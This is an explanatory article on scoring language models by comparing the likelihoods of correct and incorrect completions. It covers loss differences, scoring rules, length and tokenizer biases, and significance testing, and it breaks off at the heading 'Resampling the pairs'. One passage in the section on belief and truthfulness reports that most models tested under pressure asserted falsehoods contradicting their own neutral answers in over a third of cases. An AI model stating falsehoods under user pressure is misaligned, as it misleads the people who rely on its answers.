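# Comparing the likelihood of correct and incorrect completions to measure what a language model believes

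## What is scored, and what the score is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot produces its answers by repeatedly drawing on those probabilities. Researchers can also use the probabilities without having the model write anything. They take a prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is", add one correct and one incorrect completion, and compute the probability the model assigns to each. They do this for many such pairs and use how often the correct completion gets the higher probability as a measure of what the model has learned or, as some papers more boldly put it, what it believes.

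Much recent work relies on this comparison. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used it to track how a model's knowledge changes when its training data repeats falsehoods. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) used it to test whether a model trained on both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems comes to favour the correct ones. The March 2026 version used the paired comparison as its main metric and found that models clearly favoured correct solutions when the errors had no pattern. The fourth version, in November, concluded that a model can score well on such comparisons by reproducing the frequencies in its training data, without any preference for correct answers. How this can happen depends on what the score includes.

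### From tokens to a score

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model works on. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In Krestnikov's main experiments, every character is a token, and the vocabulary has about 57 tokens. At each position, the model computes a conditional probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is the probability that the token comes next given all the tokens before it. These probabilities add up to 1.

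A completion usually has several tokens. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the part of the completion already passed. Suppose that a tokenizer cuts "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.40 after the prompt, and "berra" a probability of 0.75 after the prompt plus "Can", then "Canberra" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

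Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign to make the result positive. The outcome is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, also known as the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A lower NLL means a more probable completion. Every term in the sum depends on the prompt, but the sum starts at the completion's first token. Churina and colleagues call leaving out the prompt's own tokens "masking the prompt". With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the NLL of "Canberra" is 0.92 + 0.29, or about 1.20 nats. If "Sydney" consists of "Syd" with probability 0.25 and "ney" with probability 0.80, its probability is 0.20 and its NLL is about 1.61 nats.

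The paired loss difference subtracts the correct completion's NLL from the incorrect one's. Writing $y^+$ for the correct completion and $y^-$ for the incorrect one,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}(y^- \mid x) - \mathrm{NLL}(y^+ \mid x) = \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Here the difference is about 0.41 nats, the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, so the model makes Canberra one and a half times as probable as Sydney. A difference of zero would mean the two were equally probable, and a negative one would mean Sydney was more probable. The score doesn't include the remaining half of the probability, which is spread over all other continuations.

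Papers differ on whether to add up the token losses or average them. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) describes both conventions, with the sum used for whole sentences under a language model and the mean per token for translations. Churina and colleagues use the sum, whereas Krestnikov's pair accuracy uses the mean. Both city names in the example have two tokens, so averaging halves the difference to 0.20 nats but doesn't change which name has the lower loss. When completions differ in length, the one with the lower total loss may not have the lower mean loss.

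One pair says little about a model, so researchers collect many. Pair accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the correct completion has the lower mean NLL per token:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{|y_i^+|} < \frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and as 0 otherwise. The table adds three questions from the list that Churina and colleagues used. The probabilities are again invented, the differences use summed losses, and the two completions of each pair have equally many tokens.

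| Question | Correct completion | Incorrect completion | Paired loss difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, 0.30 | Sydney, 0.20 | +0.41 |
| Square root of 49 | 7, 0.60 | 8, 0.05 | +2.48 |
| Inability to sleep | insomnia, 0.22 | narcolepsy, 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Atomic number of gold | 79, 0.10 | 78, 0.16 | −0.47 |

The average difference is +0.63 nats and the pair accuracy is 75%. Nearly all of the average comes from the square root pair, and without it the average drops to 0.01. Pair accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it gives the insomnia question full credit even though the model hardly separates the two words. The two measures can also rank models differently in real data. In the March version of his paper, Krestnikov scored four models that differed only in their random seed on 4,951 pairs. The model with the largest average difference, 0.0494 nats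 per token, had a pair accuracy of 84.2%, while the model with the highest pair accuracy, 86.0%, had a slightly smaller average difference of 0.0483.

### From grammar to facts

The comparison began as a test of grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a neural network the opening of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and checked whether it made "are" more probable than "is". Their language model made the wrong verb form more probable in only 6.78% of cases overall, but it did worse than chance in the hardest cases, where several nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. The argument for choosing test sentences deliberately was that most English sentences are easy, so an average over ordinary text hides this failure. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation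 of Language Models*, then automatically generated large numbers of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one.

Machine translation researchers took up the idea at about the same time. In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) built about 97,000 pairs, each consisting of a human translation from English into German and a copy with one deliberate error. He defined accuracy as the share of pairs in which the system scored the human translation higher. Three systems had similar results on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, but their accuracies on subject-verb agreement were 90.7%, 85.2% and 82.3% when more than 15 words separated the subject and verb. Sennrich also warned that the comparison covers only two given texts and doesn't show what the system would write by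 itself, a limit that applies to every later use of the method. In one of his examples, a system scored the wrong verb form higher, although its own best translation of the sentence was correct.

Later grammatical tests often use a prompt and completion. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares the scores of "is good." and "are good." after the shared opening "The teacher", which is not scored.

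Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that the probability of a sentence reflects how likely people are to express its message as well as whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because few people write about several moons. A good minimal pair controls for this by keeping the message the same and varying only the grammar. Pairs of true and false statements cannot do this because their messages differ, so the result depends on how often people state each claim as well as on whether it is true.

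In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) applied the contrast to facts, with word frequency in mind. Earlier tests had checked whether the right answer ranked first among a model's predictions. That penalises models on questions with several right answers and favours words that often occur together. One model ranked "Hindu" first after the name of the philosopher Adi Shankara even when the prompt stated that he was against that religion. Their contrastive knowledge assessment keeps the answer fixed and changes the relation in the prompt, such as from "is the subclass of" to "is the parent class of". It divides the answer's probability after the true relation by its average probability after false ones, and a fact counts as wrongly learned if the ratio is below 1. By this measure, Google's T5-base had wrongly learned 48.1% of a sample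 of 100 facts.

*Polyglot or Not?* (Schott, Furman and Bhat, 2023) instead kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", it compared the probability of the true answer, France, with that of a false one such as Italy. This is the paired comparison in its present form, although the paper scored only the first token of each answer. Across 20 languages, Meta's LLaMA-33B gave the true answer the higher probability in 79.3% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to whole sentences. It compared one true completion with three false ones, scoring each by its mean log-probability per token. The best model tested gave the true sentence the highest score in 58% of the Wikipedia examples, where guessing would give 25%.

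### Why researchers use it, and what access it needs

The method is appealing largely because nobody has to read or grade generated text. Muhlgay and colleagues add that sampling a model's own writing mostly tests facts the model tends to mention and misses rare ones, whereas a fixed list of pairs lets the researcher choose which facts to test.

The method also works on models that cannot answer questions. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could know English grammar perfectly and still fail when someone asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Krestnikov's smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), learned from little besides worked mathematics. Asking them questions about it would be pointless, but the probabilities they assign to completions can still be measured.

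The paired loss difference also measures how much a model favours one completion over the other. If its margin in favour of Canberra shrinks from 2 nats to 0.1, the difference changes, but the result of a right-or-wrong test stays the same. Churina and colleagues made use of this by scoring the same pairs at successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during training.

This method requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can score any text with it. Companies that sell access through an API (an interface for other programs) decide which probabilities to return. In 2023, Schott and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely next tokens for GPT-3 and no probabilities for GPT-4. Access then widened for a while. OpenAI's guide *using logprobs* describes an option that returns log-probabilities, or logprobs,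 for the tokens a model outputs, and Google's Eric Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the same for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Neither option scores text that the user supplies, so a researcher can at best compare the first tokens of "Canberra" and "Sydney", and only when both are on the returned list.

By 2026 even this was becoming scarce. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives the GPT-5 series' error message as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2026 a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could still get logprobs from both models by switching reasoning off. On Google's forum, a report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* says that logprobs stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1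 Pro. Around August, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reported none from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are customers' reports, and they do not cover models released since. As a result, researchers use models whose parameters are public or that they trained themselves. Churina and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Krestnikov's largest model has about 3 billion.

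### Belief, accuracy and truthfulness

A high pair accuracy can pass for evidence of several things that are worth keeping apart.

A model's beliefs are what it treats as true. Churina and colleagues define belief by the score itself, as a preference between two competing answers to a prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the French capital. A difference of 0.41 nats after one prompt does not establish belief in this stricter sense. Some also question whether "belief" is the right word for a language model.

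Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right, whereas pair accuracy considers only two candidate answers. In the Australian example, half of the total probability lies outside the pair. If Melbourne had 0.35 of the total, a model that always gives its most probable answer would wrongly answer Melbourne, but the pair would still count as a success.

Truthfulness is whether a model avoids asserting falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging it by comparing a system's statements with the world, without reference to the system's beliefs. The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that reply would be perfectly truthful. When a test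 instead compares the likelihoods of a correct and an incorrect completion, the model asserts nothing and cannot abstain.

A model can also assert something that contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Ren and colleagues pressured models to state falsehoods that contradicted their own answers to neutral questions, and most of the models stated them in more than a third of cases. A model could favour Canberra as Australia's capital on every paired test and still write "Sydney" when a user's instructions encourage that answer.

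Lin and colleagues also ran a version of their test that used only probabilities. The score was the total probability of the true reference answers divided by the total probability of the true and false ones. Larger models scored worse than smaller ones, and none did significantly better than guessing. Because the probabilities would be the same in either case, this could mean that the larger models believe more superstitions, or equally that they are better at estimating what people write about things like broken mirrors, which is what they are trained to do.

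## What cancels within a pair, and what does not

The result on broken mirrors has two explanations because truth isn't the only thing that affects a sentence's probability. Hu and colleagues worked out when pairing cancels the other influences in tests of grammar, and their equations also help explain why the cancellation doesn't carry over to facts.

### How grammar pairs cancel the message

In their account, a writer starts with a message $m$ and either puts it into words by the rules of the language ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

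$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

Here $P(m)$ is how likely people are to express the message, $P(g \mid m)$ is how likely they are to make an error, or to avoid one, when expressing it, and $P(s \mid m, g)$ is how likely they are to produce this exact string given both. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical string, that errors have a small probability $\epsilon$, and that two errors are much rarer than one.

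In a minimal pair, one string is the grammatical expression of a message, and the other contains a single grammatical error and almost certainly comes from an attempt to express the same message. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" form a minimal pair, but "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" do not, because a writer would have to make several errors to get from one to the other.

Nearly all the probability of the grammatical string comes from its own message, so $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$. For the ungrammatical string $s'$, the derivation gives $\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$, where $A$ is a roughly constant term. It covers the number of different errors a writer could make and the other messages that lie one error away. Subtracting one from the other leaves

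$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log \epsilon - \log A,$$

and the message has dropped out. Suppose that $\epsilon A$ is one in a thousand (again an invented number). A message with a probability of $10^{-6}$ then gives a correct string at $10^{-6}$ and a faulty one at $10^{-9}$. A much rarer message gives $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$. The difference is 6.9 nats in both pairs, yet the faulty string about the common message is a thousand times as probable as the correct string about the rare one.

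Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Chinese. One was that the log-probabilities of the two strings in a pair would rise and fall together, but less closely the more their meanings differed. This held in both languages. It is weak evidence by itself, since two sentences that share all but one of their words would have similar probabilities under almost any theory. A more telling prediction was that the difference in log-probability within a pair would track how much worse people rate the faulty sentence. It did, although the expected weakening of this relationship for loosely matched pairs was clear only in English.

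The last prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences from all pairs are pooled. Hu and colleagues tried five scores, and none exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, although the same models ranked about 80% of the intact pairs correctly. The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some cut-off should divide the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such cut-off can exist. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so for any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical ones have a lower probability.

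When the messages don't match, the incorrect version can be more probable because its message is more common, as with GPT-2 and the moons. Similarly, a model may have learned the grammar and still make "He went to the store herself" more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few people write about anyone called Cordelia.

### Why the claim does not cancel

The two sentences in a factual pair always express different messages. Since $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$ for both "The capital of Turkey is Ankara" and "The capital of Turkey is Istanbul", the difference between their log probabilities is approximately the difference in $\log P(m)$ between their messages. Designers of grammar pairs try to remove this difference.

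The prompt does cancel. Both completions follow the same words, so the probability of those words drops out, however odd they are. To see what remains, it helps to separate two things that Hu and colleagues fold into the message, namely the claim $c$ and the choice of words for it. If each completion expresses one claim, then

$$\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(c^+ \mid x)}{P(c^- \mid x)}}_{\text{claim}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(y^+ \mid c^+, x)}{P(y^- \mid c^-, x)}}_{\text{wording}}.$$

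If a model predicts its training text well, the claim term compares how often text with this opening goes on to make each claim. The wording term compares how often writers who make each claim choose the exact words of its completion. Truth affects the score only to the extent that people state the true claim more often than the false one.

One example is the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The prompt is "Humans use", the correct completion is "virtually all of their brains" and the incorrect one is "only ten percent of their brains". Suppose that 6 in 1,000 texts with this opening state the myth and 2 in 1,000 state the truth. Suppose also that half of the texts stating the myth use the test's wording, because it is a stock phrase, but only a tenth of those stating the truth do. The claim term is then log(2/6), or −1.10 nats, and the wording term is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61.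 The paired loss difference is −2.71 nats, so the false completion is 15 times as probable. Even if writers stated the truth and the myth equally often, the false completion would be five times as probable because of its wording. The two completions would be equally probable only if writers stated the truth five times as often as the myth.

Common words have an advantage in both terms. "Heart attack" is a more likely wording than "myocardial infarction" for the same claim. Istanbul also appears in far more text than Ankara, so a model that has learned little about capitals will tend to give Istanbul a higher probability.

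A word can also gain probability just by fitting the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) scored sentence pairs with models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket either "by the explorer", which is unlikely, or "by the brake", which is impossible, but "brake" is the word related to cars. On pairs of this kind, every model performed at or below chance, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. Relatedness also mattered in easier comparisons. When the possible sentence had a doctor discovering a cure, models did worse if the impossible one replaced "doctor" with "medication" than if it used "stamp". So even when two sentences differ in only one word, the context can suggest one of the words much more strongly than the other.

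One way to cancel the effect of wording is to score the same statement in two contexts. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) computed a statement's log-probability after a description of factual statements and subtracted its log-probability after a description of non-factual ones. Rare words and odd phrasing lower both numbers, so much of their effect should disappear. They tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The factual description alone gave 0.63, the non-factual one gave 0.60, and the difference gave 0.69.

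That is an improvement, but the contrast still puts many statements in the wrong order. It scored 0.78 in English, against 0.73 for ordinary NLL, but only 0.58 in Hindi. Asking the models whether each statement was true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" did about as well overall, at 0.69. The contrast also doesn't remove the claim term entirely, because a myth that many writers present as fact will probably fit the factual description too.

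### Length and the choice of scoring rule

Every additional token multiplies a completion's probability by a number below 1, so the summed NLL can only grow with length. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, but that can reverse the result. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Ankara" into two tokens, which a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and keeps "Istanbul" as a single token with a probability of 0.4. The summed NLL is 1.31 nats for Ankara and 0.92 for Istanbul, which favors Istanbul. Dividing by the number of tokens lowers Ankara's score to 0.65 and leaves Istanbul's at 0.92, so the comparison now favors Ankara.

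Only the summed version of the paired loss difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two completions' probabilities, here 0.27 and 0.40. The mean loss measures how predictable the average token is, so it favors completions whose later tokens follow almost automatically from the earlier ones. If "Ankara" had a third token with a probability of 0.99, its mean loss would drop to 0.44, even though the completion would be slightly less probable.

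Two other corrections are common. One divides by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text. The other is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which subtracts the log-probability that the completion has without the question. In practice, researchers measure this after a neutral opening such as "Answer:". If Ankara has a probability of 0.0003 there and Istanbul 0.002, the question makes Ankara 900 times as probable as before and Istanbul 200 times. The four rules then split evenly on the same model and the same pair:

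| Scoring rule | Ankara | Istanbul | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL (lower is better) | 1.31 | 0.92 | Istanbul |
| Mean NLL per token (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.92 | Ankara |
| Mean NLL per character (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.11 | Istanbul |
| PMI (higher is better) | 6.80 | 5.30 | Ankara |

PMI gives the right answer here because it discounts the more common name, but it can overcorrect. Suppose the model gives Sivas, a much smaller Turkish city, a probability of 0.001 after the question and one in a million after "Answer:". The question makes Sivas a thousand times as probable, so PMI ranks it above Ankara, even though Ankara is 270 times as probable as Sivas after the question.

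Researchers haven't settled on one rule for scoring completions. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, measures a model's knowledge of a fact by the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. It defines knowledge relative to a scoring method, so a model can know a fact under the sum of token log-probabilities but not under their mean. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw log-likelihood for grammar, log-likelihood divided by character count for five question sets, and PMI for three others, all in a single evaluation.

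Tests comparing the rules don't show a consistent winner. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) often got better results from scoring per character than per token on the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag and PIQA, but often found the reverse for models that had learned to output answer labels. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, dividing by length in bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' accuracy on tasks where the answers differed slightly in length. For the short factual statements that Srey and colleagues used, dividing their contrast by length made practically no difference (0.6888 against 0.6894), but that contrast scores the same text on both sides, so there was little length bias to remove.

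*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text were evaluated in two reasonable ways, which ranked them in largely opposite orders. The training corpus that came first in one ranking came last in the other. The two evaluations differed in five respects, including how they presented the questions, so the scoring rule wasn't the only cause of the reversal and may not have been the main one. When Qian and colleagues changed one choice at a time across 26 models with 2 billion parameters, dividing by the number of characters did better in only 55% of comparisons. PMI was good at separating those models from chance, but its scores often failed to rise during training. In larger models, it also lost its advantage in separating models from chance. The comparison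 favors steady, informative scores, which don't necessarily measure knowledge.

### A length effect that looked like a preference

Length affected a central result in Krestnikov's paper. In one condition, the training text gave one correct and one incorrect solution to every problem. The errors were coherent, meaning that they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Since each solution appeared equally often, a model that only reproduced the frequencies should have favoured neither. Yet in the March version, the three smaller model sizes had pair accuracies of only 43.5% to 45.8%. Krestnikov interpreted this as a real preference, arguing that the false rules produced shorter or simpler text and that the models favoured whatever was easier to compress.

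In a related experiment, correct completions averaged 88.4 tokens and incorrect ones 87.6. Controlling for length lowered pair accuracy only from 47.2% to 46.2%, so he concluded that length didn't drive his results.

The November version used a different score, the family share, and reached a different view of the shortfall. The family share is the probability of the correct completion divided by the total probability of the correct completion and every incorrect completion that the error generator could have written. With a single false rule, there is only one such incorrect completion, so a model with no preference between the two would have a share of 50%. The false completions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and the shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across model sizes. On the length-matched subset, which keeps only problems whose two completions have the same number of tokens, the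 shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

The average difference of half a token is small for completions of more than 80 tokens, but it is spread unevenly across problems. In a companion corpus, 561 of 915 problems had completions of equal length, so the whole difference came from the other 354. Length doesn't explain all of the shortfall, since the shares for length-matched pairs are still slightly below 50%. Krestnikov notes that a model that hasn't learned the arithmetic can also score below 50% without preferring the false answer.

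A similar gap appeared even in a separate experiment with 86-million-parameter models trained only on correct solutions. These models should have scored close to 100%, but their family share was 80.9% on all problems and 91.0% on the length-matched subset. The higher share on the matched subset may come partly from those problems being easier. Matching also discards data. When the errors were random, varying unpredictably from problem to problem, only 359 of 1,101 problems in the companion corpus had completions of equal length.

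### What the tokenizer changes

In principle, the way a tokenizer splits a word shouldn't affect the word's probability. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) measured how much it does. Tokenizer algorithms rank candidate pieces of text and add those above a cut-off to the vocabulary. Pieces just above and just below the cut-off are similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of being in the vocabulary. In a small model, inclusion multiplied the probability of a piece's characters by up to 17, or 2.8 nats, which is more than any difference in the previous section's four-question table. If a false answer is a single token and the correct one is not, part of the measured preference may come from the vocabulary.

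Krestnikov also trained his smallest models with byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent character sequences into single tokens. Pair accuracy was 75.9% for random errors and 49.3% for coherent ones, up from 65.3% and 43.5% with one token per character. The move towards 50% in the coherent condition fits the length explanation. But these were newly trained models, so the tokenizer may have changed what they learned as well as how the test scored it.

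### Pairs unlike the model's own text

A pair can also mislead when the model would generate neither completion. Vamvas and Sennrich showed this for machine translation in 2021 by testing hypotheses they knew to be implausible, including that English–German systems constantly replace nouns with *Ding* ("thing") and that they use the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. Real output from these systems almost never contains either fault.

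A small system trained to imitate a larger one scored the faulty version higher in 5.3% of the *Ding* pairs and 8.8% of the genitive pairs when the pairs were built from human translations. When Vamvas and Sennrich rebuilt them from machine translations, the rates dropped to 1.3% and 0.4%. They attributed the drop to the scores of the human translations, which were much further below that of the system's own best translation, because rankings among such unlikely texts were a poor guide to what the system would produce.

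The change also affected results for a plausible fault, leaving out clauses. On pairs that tested for this, the small system's accuracy was 71.3% with human translations and 86.3% with machine ones. However, the machine-made sets were probably easier, because Vamvas and Sennrich dropped sentences they couldn't check automatically. The genitive set shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. They still recommend human-written pairs for testing how a system handles unusual text.

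For factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues similarly sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model under test, had another model mark them as right or wrong, and used the wrong ones as competitors. Wrong answers picked at random from all possible names would often be too easy to rule out. However, the correct answer may never appear among the model's own answers, and the researchers had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of questions on average.

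### Building better pairs

The two completions should be answers of the same kind, fit the prompt equally well grammatically, and have the same number of tokens under the tested model's tokenizer. Token counts need to be checked again for a model with a different tokenizer. Ending both completions with a full stop also helps. Without it, the probability of "Istanbul" includes every text that starts with that word, such as "Istanbul's old rival, Ankara".

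Where possible, each answer should be correct in one pair and incorrect in another. Ankara can be the right answer for Turkey and the wrong one for Morocco, with Rabat the other way round. Suppose that Ankara has an advantage of 1 nat over Rabat after any prompt, whether from its frequency, its length or its tokens, and that the model otherwise favours the right answer by 0.5 nats. The paired loss differences are then +1.5 for Turkey and −0.5 for Morocco, and their average is the correct 0.5. Swapping doesn't correct pair accuracy, which still counts one success and one failure. Nor does it remove an advantage that an answer has only after a particular prompt, such as one created by a popular myth about Turkey. Correcting for that requires an estimate of how often the training text states each claim.

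Testing several wordings of each prompt and answer shows whether a result depends on a stock phrase. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see the results and report both summed and per-token scores, because if the preferred answer changes between them, the result does not yet show what the model believes about the fact. The implausible hypotheses of Vamvas and Sennrich suggest also including some pairs with an error that the model never makes in its own writing. If the model fails 5% of those pairs, a 5% failure rate on the errors under study is no evidence that the model makes them.

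## From pairs to a claim: Wilcoxon tests, bootstraps and training seeds

Even a carefully built set of pairs is a sample of the pairs a researcher could have written. The trained model is also a sample, since repeating the training with another random seed would produce a slightly different model. An average score is therefore uncertain in two ways, and many of the usual statistical procedures account for only one.

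*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model artifact, which is the particular trained model being tested, from the procedure used to train it. A test over thousands of pairs can show that one artifact gives correct completions a higher probability. But supporting a claim about a procedure, such as "training on contradictory text makes models favour correct answers", takes several training runs.

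The November version of Krestnikov's paper illustrates how large the two uncertainties can be. He trained four 86-million-parameter models with different seeds and computed the family share of each. The 95% intervals over problems were 58.7–60.4%, 57.5–59.3%, 57.2–59.0% and 59.0–60.7%. Each interval is less than two percentage points wide, but the last two meet only at 59.0%. If he had trained only the fourth model, his reported interval would have excluded the central estimates of the second and third.

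Likelihood scoring avoids a third uncertainty, which is that a model that writes its answers may give a different one each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that using the model's probabilities directly removes this variation between answers. In its example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with grading one written answer per question.

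### The Wilcoxon test on six pairs

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test deals with uncertainty over pairs for one trained model. Krestnikov ran it on the paired loss differences of each model. Six invented differences, in nats per token, are enough to show how it works. The first step is to ignore the signs and rank the differences by size:

| Paired loss difference | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
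|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The second step is to add up the ranks of the positive differences, 6 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 16, and those of the negative ones, 2 + 3 = 5. If the model had no tendency either way, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The last step is to count the patterns at least as favourable to the correct completions as the observed one, those whose negative ranks sum to 5 or less. There are ten: no negative ranks, any single rank from 1 to 5, and the combinations 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. The one-sided p-value is 10/64, or about 0.16, so a model with no tendency would do at least this well about one time in six.

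The sign test is simpler and, like pair accuracy, uses only the direction of each difference, not its size. Four of the six differences are positive, so the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at least four heads in six throws, which is 22/64, or 0.34. The Wilcoxon test gives a smaller p-value here because the two negative differences are small.

The Wilcoxon test needs stronger assumptions in return. Both tests require independent pairs, but the Wilcoxon test also requires the differences to be symmetric around zero when there is no effect, so a small p-value can reflect an asymmetric distribution as well as a shifted one. It also treats the sizes of the differences as comparable across pairs, so 0.10 on an algebra problem outranks 0.06 on a derivative. Krestnikov's version is also one-sided, testing only for a preference for correct completions, so a model that clearly favoured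 incorrect ones would get a p-value close to 1.

### When the summaries disagree

Real paired differences are often asymmetric. One distribution in Krestnikov's paper has a mean of +0.048 nats per token and a median of +0.025, with 81.5% of the differences above zero. A minority of pairs with large margins raises the mean to almost twice the median. Over an 88-token completion, roughly the average length in one of his experiments, the mean difference adds up to 4.2 nats, making the correct completion 68 times as probable as the incorrect one. The median difference adds up to 2.2 nats, making it 9 times as probable.

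With enough asymmetry, the summaries can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that 60% of the differences are −0.01 and 40% are +0.05. The median is negative and pair accuracy is 40%, so a sign test on a large sample would indicate that the model favours incorrect completions. The mean is +0.014, and the positive differences have the highest ranks and make up 64% of the rank total, so a Wilcoxon test would indicate that the model favours correct ones. Both results are valid, because the incorrect completion is slightly more likely in most pairs and the correct one is more likely by a larger margin in the rest.

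An exploratory experiment in the March version had a similar result. Krestnikov trained models on descriptions of an invented world in which half of the observations followed a coherent set of false rules. Pair accuracy was 46.6%, the mean difference was +0.019 and the Wilcoxon p-value was about 0.05. He called the result inconclusive and suggested the same explanation, that the models slightly preferred the false statement in many pairs and more strongly preferred the true statement in fewer pairs.

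Krestnikov also describes pair accuracy as equivalent to the common language effect size, which McGraw and Wong proposed in 1992, but pair accuracy estimates only the paired version of that measure, the probability that a difference within a pair is positive. The usual version is the probability that a value drawn at random from one group exceeds a value drawn independently from another. The two can differ. If three correct completions have losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and their incorrect partners have losses of 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, every incorrect completion has a higher loss than its partner, so pair accuracy is 100%. When the correct and incorrect completions are drawn independently, the incorrect one has the higher loss in only six of the nine combinations, or 67%. Hu and colleagues found the same gap in grammar when they pooled the sentences from all pairs.

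### Resampling the pairs

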